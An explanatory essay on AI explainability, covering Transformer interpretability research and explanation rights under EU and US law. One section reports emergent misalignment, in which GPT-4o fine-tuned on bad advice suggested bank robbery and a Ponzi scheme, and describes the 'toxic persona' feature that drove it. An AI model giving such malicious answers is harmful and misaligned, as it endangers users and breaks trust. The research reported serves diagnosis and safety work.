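# Why explaining complex AI systems matters for research and for transparency law

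## What makes a Transformer hard to explain, and what would count as an explanation?

Explainability in artificial intelligence concerns whether people can say why an AI system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. This is hardest for systems that developers train on data instead of programming by hand, because nobody wrote the rules those systems follow. Today's chatbots and AI agents are trained this way. They run on Transformers, neural networks that process text in small pieces and compute which piece is likely to come next. Developers can inspect every number inside a Transformer but still cannot fully explain how it produced a given answer.

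Researchers want explanations so they can find errors and predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. Legislators, including the European Union's, want people to be able to challenge automated decisions and authorities to be able to check the systems behind them. But a duty to disclose information, a right to have a decision explained, and a scientific account of a mechanism are different things, and providing for one may not help with the others.

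### From text to the next token

Most readers would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". So does GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this sentence and many others with the same structure to work out how the model arrives at the name.

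All models of this type follow the same general procedure, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out step by step. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; the example has fourteen. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a large table. The vectors, one for each position in the text, then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so each position carries a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

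A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions; GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. For position $i$, a head computes a share $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The shares add up to 1, and the head's output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that the head acquired in training. A head working at the final "to" can therefore put most of its share on "Mary" and carry information about that name to the end of the sentence. The layer's other part, a feed-forward block, transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the rest of the text.

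After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model uses only the final position, here the last "to", because a head can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so only this position has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. The software then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

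The entries of the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and one particular text. (The shares $a_{ij}$ go by the name of "attention weights" in the literature, which is unfortunate, because they are activations.)

### Why the weights do not explain the output

Someone who has the weights can repeat the whole calculation for the Mary sentence and look at any intermediate value, but they can't read off what the values mean. A programmer's code has variable names and comments, whereas training only adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to the text in its training data, without labeling any weight with its purpose. The number of values adds to the difficulty. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers* has 32 layers and carries 4,096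 numbers at each position, so a text of fourteen tokens produces about 1.8 million residual-stream values, not counting those computed inside the layers.

Ferrando and colleagues show that the additive structure lets us split the score for "Mary" into a sum with one term for each component. For GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms if we hold a final rescaling step fixed: 144 for the heads, 12 for the feed-forward blocks and one for the original token vector. The sum is correct, but it is a poor explanation. It may show that a head in the tenth layer raised the score for "Mary" by a certain amount, but not why that head favored "Mary" over "John". That depends on what earlier heads had added to the residual stream, and their output depended on heads earlier still.

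Components also do not have fixed jobs that could simply be listed. Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled all three, the model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name took over. An examiner who had watched the intact model process the unaltered sentence would have had no reason to mention these other heads.

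### What different explanations of "Mary" tell

Researchers can describe the behaviour without looking inside the model. Across 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name's average probability was only 49%, however, since much of the rest went to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored the same model's completions as right or wrong and reported 79.7% accuracy. This is compatible with the 99.3% figure because a completion counted as right only if it was the expected word, not merely if the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. These are different measures of how well the model does the task, and none of them shows how it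 does it.

An attribution divides responsibility for the output among the input words. The simplest method is to delete a word, run the model again and record how much the probability of "Mary" changes. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses a more refined method, which splits each attention block's contribution to a candidate word's score among the input tokens. The result is usually a number beside each word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that separate scores cannot capture a link between words, and gives the example of a fact-checking model for which the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Similarly, John is ruled out because his name occurs twice, and a score on each occurrence does not show that.

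An account of the mechanism can. By swapping in activations from sentences with unrelated names and watching the effect on the output, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a subset of components responsible for the behaviour, made up of 26 attention heads. They describe its working as a procedure:

1. Some heads, active at the second "John", register that this name has appeared before.
2. Other heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the copying heads away from "John".
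3. The copying heads put their share on the name that remains, "Mary", and raise its score.

The second step passes along information about both the name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. Few people would have guessed this from the model's answers. The explanation is still incomplete. Some heads in the circuit make the right answer less likely, and the researchers only speculate about why. They also left the feed-forward blocks out of their analysis, although disabling all of these blocks after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. And GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022.

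### What people want explained, and who they are

Much confusion goes away once one asks what is being explained. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this the *explanandum*, a term from philosophy, and distinguishes it from the heat map or text that the user sees. For AI systems, it helps to separate four things that might be explained.

| What is to be explained | The question, for the Mary sentence | Who usually needs it |
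|---|---|---|
| One decision | Why did "Mary" come out here? | The person affected |
| General behaviour | How often is the name right, and on which sentences does the model fail? | The deployer; also the regulator |
| Internal mechanism | Which components produce the name, and how? | The researcher or developer |
| How the system was built and tested | What text went into training, and what tests did the developer run? | The regulator or auditor |

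When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, the rejected applicant is the affected person. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) reports that such people want an explanation so they can contest the outcome or seek recourse, while those who act on a system's output want to know how far to trust it. The bank is the deployer, the EU AI Act's term for a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that a deployer may ask whether the system can inform its employees' decisions and cut costs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes regulators and auditors as looking for evidence of compliance, often rigorous documentation.

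The right-hand column gives only the usual case. *On the Impact of Explanations* also names discrimination as something affected people want to learn about, which is mostly a matter of general behaviour. An applicant can receive an accurate explanation of her own rejection and still not know whether the bank treats people like her worse than others. Similarly, a regulator investigating a failure may need the mechanism as well as the paperwork. Still, explaining one object does not replace explaining another. For example, a complete map of the 26 heads does not list the training data, and test results do not tell an applicant why the bank rejected her.

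The explanations people get also differ from the ones they need. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews with organisations that used explanation techniques. It found that explanations of single outputs went overwhelmingly to the organisations' own engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, and seldom reached the people the decisions were about. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) suggests that one account of a mechanism could serve several audiences if the level of detail is adjusted, but acknowledges that this needs testing with those audiences.

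### Interpretability, explainability, transparency

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" do not help keep these things apart, because sources define them differently. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework that the US standards institute published in 2023, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. An account of the mechanism therefore belongs under explainability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, nearly reverses the last two definitions. It calls a model interpretable if a person can grasp its workings from its internal structure, or if it at least shows some link between input and output, and explainable if it can supply explicit descriptions of what informed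 its decisions. The survey then uses the two words interchangeably.

Of the 15 practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds usage still inconsistent. A specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), notes the same problem and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines this as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so the same system may be explainable to an engineer but not to a loan applicant.

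The following working definitions are based on how language model researchers mostly use these terms. Interpretability is research into how a model produces its outputs, including its internal mechanisms. An explanation is an account given to a particular audience, and explainability is the possibility of giving one. Transparency is broader. It concerns what information about a system is available and to whom, and it does not require understanding the system. A developer can be transparent about its training data, its tests and even its weights while nobody, including the developer, can explain why the model wrote "Mary".

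### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Suppose someone explains the Mary sentence like this: John is doing the giving, people do not give drinks to themselves, so the drink must go to Mary. That is plausible. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe suggests something cruder, in which the model detects a repeated name and avoids it. To exploit this, they wrote passages in which Mary's name occurs twice as well. In one, the two go to the store, a separate sentence adds that "Mary had a good day", and only then does John hand over a bottle of milk, with the recipient left for the model to fill in. Mary's good day has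 no bearing on who gets the milk, so a model that reasoned about givers and receivers should not care about it. In fact the share of cases in which GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length was not to blame. The story about giving is therefore at best an incomplete account of what the model does, however natural it sounds. (The researchers admit that they do not fully understand what happens in the altered passages either, and that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit.)

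The gap between how plausible an explanation is and how faithful it is to the model becomes dangerous when the stakes are higher. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

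Asking people to rate explanations does not solve the problem, because anyone able to see whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not prove that it matches the process either, and Sun treats usefulness as a separate quality, utility. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, even though every highlight would be false as a statement about what influenced the model.

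They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will depart somewhere from the process it describes, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and use. It also matters what a researcher has measured. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean how closely their circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's performance, and by that measure it reaches 87%. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came about as close.

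## Why do researchers want to know how these models work?

Researchers who study how models work expect the knowledge to be useful for five main reasons, even though knowing which 26 attention heads produce "Mary" does not make GPT-2 small any better at completing sentences. They think it can reveal when a model gets right answers for the wrong reasons, predict failures that tests did not cover, help developers diagnose and repair faults, teach people things the model has learned that they don't know, and guide the design of better models. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in strength, and some of it comes from systems other than Transformers.

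### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The best-known example is older than the Transformer. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large medical project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

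Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A method that learns if-then rules was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One of them assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with asthma than to other patients.

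Asthmatics in the data did have a below-average risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients like them, who needed that care. Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem, because researchers usually test a model on patients held back from the same data. The asthmatics in that group had received intensive care too, so the rule would have made the model's predictions look more accurate.

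The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend not admitting them. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight they could change.

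Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, using a newer kind of readable model. It computes a patient's risk as a sum:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $g$ is a fixed function that converts a probability into a score, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own, such as one showing how risk changes with age, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features. The model again showed the asthma pattern, along with two similar patterns that looked suspicious, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. A doctor can delete or redraw any of these curves. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, which recovers much of the neural networks' earlier lead of about 0.02 on this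 dataset.

The case shows that a model with good accuracy figures can still make dangerous errors. The researchers found the error in a readable model and inferred that the neural networks shared it, without looking inside them. The case therefore supports using readable models as much as it supports explaining opaque ones. But a readable model of this kind, which adds up a few dozen curves, cannot hold a conversation, so it isn't an option for chatbots.

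### Failures that the tests did not sample

Developers can test only a small fraction of what users will type. But a model that uses a generally valid method to get its answers should keep getting them right when irrelevant details change. Researchers might therefore be able to predict wrong answers, before anyone has marked them, by checking whether the model is still using that method. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

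One of the tasks uses the kind of sentence that ends in "Mary". The value that matters partway through the computation is a position: whether the name to repeat came first or second in the sentence. The method that worked best, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Using sentences that the model completes correctly, find the part of its activations that holds this value.
2. Run the model on a new sentence, copy that part of the activations, and paste it in while the model processes one of the old sentences.
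3. See whether the model now gives the name in the position that the pasted value should indicate.

The researchers repeat this with $k$ old sentences and count the successes:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(x) = y_i^{*}(x)\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_i(x)$ is the name the model gives for old sentence $i$ after the paste, and $y_i^{*}(x)$ is the name it ought to give if the mechanism is working. A high score predicts that the model will complete the new sentence $x$ correctly.

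Huang and colleagues then changed details that should not matter, such as the wording, the spelling or the currency symbol. When they switched to names from another language, the model's accuracy on the Mary-type sentences fell from 98% to 83%. The obvious way to guess which answers are wrong is to use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Confidence had an AUC of 0.94 for telling right answers from wrong ones on the original sentences, but only 0.77 with the foreign names, where counterfactual simulation still reached 0.997. Across ten such changes, two for each task, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight, and its AUC was on average about 14% higher than that of earlier methods.

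This approach requires someone to know the mechanism beforehand. MMLU, another of the five tasks, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from abstract algebra to international law, which have little in common beyond their format. On the unaltered questions, none of the methods that use the model's internals predicted correctness better than the model's plain confidence. The study also covers only predictions of whether an answer to a well-defined task will be correct, not the harder problem of predicting whether a chatbot will do something harmful in an unforeseen conversation.

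### Diagnosing and repairing a fault

Sometimes developers can see that a model misbehaves but not what the misbehaviour has to do with its training. If they give a chatbot some extra training (fine-tuning) on computer code with security holes, it may start to give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause. (This is not the Wang of the GPT-2 study.)

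Researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's main models, each on 6,000 bad answers in one area, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at a time. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen. Then they added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether the model would misbehave.

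The feature with the strongest effect responds mostly to text in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because that makes the bad answers more probable, and this strengthens the character's other habits too.

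The feature could also serve as a warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already much more active than before, although the model still showed no misbehaviour on the researchers' 44 test questions. Misbehaviour appeared in those tests only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

It took only 35 steps of further training on correct code to remove almost all of the model's misaligned answers, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But developers could have tried this without knowing anything about the toxic persona, so the study is better evidence that understanding a model's workings helps with diagnosis and early warning than that it helps with repair. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably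 brought it out, and were comparing models that differed only by a short round of training.

Later work supports parts of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it a better candidate for a cause than a pattern found in a model that already misbehaves. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), harmful fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of features in every model examined, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened others for refusal and empathetic language. But most of the features that changed the most had no apparent connection with misalignment, so an investigator who did not know what to look for would have had to pick out the important ones from many others.

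### Learning from models that outplay experts

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Although it is not a language model, it raises the possibility that explaining what a model has learned could teach experts something they do not know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this on some of the best chess players in the world.

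They represented a concept as a vector $v$ in the network's activations. For a given chess position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered, and looked for a simple vector that was more strongly present throughout the better line:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

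Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at move $t$ of the better and the worse line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers kept a concept only if training on examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the finished program's moves in new positions. This test of whether a concept could be taught eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

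Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and moved on to new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody had named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
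| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and "solved" means only that a player chose AlphaZero's move. There was also no comparison group of players who studied other AlphaZero games, which would have helped show whether the grandmasters had simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but think it less likely with players of this strength, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. The players also learned from examples, not from an explanation in the ordinary sense. The researchers did try to describe one concept in words, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, but they warn that this may not capture it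 fully.

### Designing better models

Developers improve model designs largely by trial and error. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that knowing how existing models work could narrow the search, and they give Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, as an example. Some attention heads in a Transformer, called induction heads, help it continue patterns in the text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses everything read so far into a summary of fixed size. Earlier state-space models had nothing like induction heads. Mamba updates its summary selectively, depending on the token it is processing, and Orgad and colleagues write that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced this feature.

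They make the claim in a single sentence with a citation and don't explain how Mamba's designers arrived at the idea. Their own definition counts a decision as a result of interpretability research only if people would not have made it otherwise, and a resemblance between a discovery and a later design can't establish that. The designers might have got the idea from induction heads, or they might only have found them useful for testing it, which would be a weaker influence. This reason has the least evidence of the five.

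Orgad and colleagues report that some researchers regard safety as the only proper goal of interpretability. These researchers see improvements in performance as a dual-use problem, because knowledge that makes models better may also make them more dangerous.

### Does interpretability have to be useful?

These examples reflect a dispute about how to judge the field. Orgad and colleagues worry that too little of its work has any practical effect. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues propose judging research by whether it supports decisions outside interpretability, such as what data to train on or when to trust an output. A study does well on this test if it states precisely what someone should do and shows by experiment that doing it helps.

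They also want researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones, not just with other interpretability techniques. This standard is demanding, because on AxBench, a benchmark they cite, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The pneumonia case meets it easily, since a readable rule changed which model the researchers were willing to use on patients. Huang and colleagues compared their method with plain confidence and theirs mostly did better, but they tested it on benchmark tasks, not in a working product.

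David Bau, another interpretability researcher, defended curiosity-driven work in 2025. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, he argued that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to usable results. The "Mary" circuit supports his argument. Orgad and colleagues class that study as groundwork that recommended no particular action, but Huang and colleagues later built on the mechanism and got some of their best predictions on the same task. Their result is still only a proof of concept, because few people need to know in advance whether a model will complete sentences about Mary and John correctly.

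The two sides disagree less than it seems. Orgad and colleagues would let exploratory research continue without demanding immediate results from it. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible and to give more credit to people who test those findings in practice, whom reviewers may now dismiss as mere engineers.

### Why governments fund it

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for a research programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness against deliberate attacks. It wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead the programme together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The reason, according to the plan as quoted by Breaking Defense, is that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced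 AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

The programme that followed, AI Forge, has a research agenda that DARPA (2026) published as a report and that draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies. DARPA's 1 June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that private industry neglects many problems that matter for national security because they have no immediate commercial application. This resembles Bau's case for research without a quick benefit, except that DARPA already knows what it wants the results for. The programme was still being set up at the time, and NSF expected a nonprofit organisation to run its forum, with a launch in summer 2026.

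On its programme page, DARPA hypothesises that this kind of research will speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. It also aims to make AI "understandable to its operators". That would include a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, but not the applicants it rejects, who have to look to the law for an explanation.

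## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

Laws give people a right to an explanation mostly so that they can use their other rights. A rejected loan applicant can correct a wrong figure in her file only if she knows that the bank relied on it, and she can complain of discrimination only if she has some idea of what counted against her. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, gives correcting errors and challenging discrimination as reasons for such laws. It also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on which right they want to exercise.

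A rejected applicant needs to be told enough about her own case to decide whether to challenge the refusal and on what grounds, but she does not need a researcher's account of how the system works.

### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well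 as the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the GDPR but in neither article. The recital is part of the preamble and is not binding on its own, so lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation.

The words "based solely on automated processing" also seemed to let a credit agency avoid Article 22 by saying that it only calculates a score and the bank makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed most of this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. But if a bank employee actually weighs the score against other evidence, the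 case may still fall outside Article 22.

### The customer who was refused a €10 phone contract

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. That information could hardly explain why she had been refused. An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that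 the company had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged that decision, which led a Vienna court to refer the case to the CJEU.

The Vienna court had first asked an expert what information CK would need. He listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor received in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

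In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The court based this partly on a comparison of the GDPR's language versions. In some languages the word for "meaningful" suggests that the information must be useful, in others that it must be important, and the English and German words can also mean that it must be easy to understand. The court decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information must satisfy all of them.

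A complex formula and a detailed description of every step both fail this test, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person to use. The judges also made clear that a complicated process does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

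An explanation must cover what the organisation "actually applied", a requirement close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. The CJEU applied this requirement to the account of equal weighting. If the actual profile differed from the one CK had received, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the actual one.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

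CK can therefore understand the decision more easily than she can check what the company tells her about it. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify it herself. In reply, the judges pointed to her separate right to see her personal data and find mistakes in it, but they did not say she must receive enough to reconstruct the score. If she suspects the explanation is untrue, she will often need an authority or a court to check it.

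The rules could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, part of which would reword Article 22. The EU has adopted the part on the AI Act. The German consultancy usd expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right that applies even if the decision is not fully automated. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text, which lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer, such as the bank, when it has made a decision "on the basis of the output" from certain high-risk systems. The company that developed the system does not owe her one. The decision must have legal effects for her or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental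 rights.

The deployer has to explain two things clearly and meaningfully:

- the role that the AI system played in the decision-making procedure
- the main elements of the decision

If a lender refuses a loan, the explanation of the system's role might be that a score below 50 leads to refusal unless an employee objects, and that no employee objected. The GDPR's phrase about "logic" does not obviously cover this information. The main elements of the decision would be the facts about the applicant that led to the refusal.

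The right in Article 86 applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing industry's association, notes that systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right covers them. EU or national law can make further exceptions. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Article 86 would then matter mainly when a person makes the decision with help from a system, because such decisions can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

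It is debatable how much detail Article 86 requires. BEUC wants courts to follow the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful" and their rights to an explanation both exist to protect other rights. It wants the explanation to reveal possible violations of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that the person can complain to the authorities. This is a broad reading of "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could plausibly reply that an applicant's income and debts are elements of its decision, but the developer's method of validating the system is not. BEUC also asks for official guidelines, and for new legislation if these prove insufficient, which suggests that the text alone may not secure what it wants.

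### When did Article 86 start to apply?

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act made it unclear when people can start using this right. Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. One exception postpones the main rules for Annex III systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027. The exceptions do not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a plain reading that article has applied since August 2026.

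Commentary on the amendment supports that reading in general terms. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), from the German firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming a blanket postponement, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged. But neither of these last two sources discusses Article 86.

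A bank could make a serious argument that nobody can yet demand an explanation under Article 86. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the bank could argue, no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III by name and that Annex III already lists credit scoring.

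According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the high-risk obligations generally apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If that limit also applies to Article 86, a bank that keeps its current system unchanged might not owe an explanation under the Act even after December 2027.

No court or EU authority appears to have settled when the right starts to apply. Even if it already applies, applicants may find it hard to use, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them is in the postponed part of the Act. Someone who doesn't know about the system is unlikely to ask what role it had.

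### Credit refusals in the United States

US law is narrower and in some ways easier to apply. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision, so no one has to argue about what "solely automated" means. But under the official commentary to Regulation B, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, and it does not have to say what would have changed the result.

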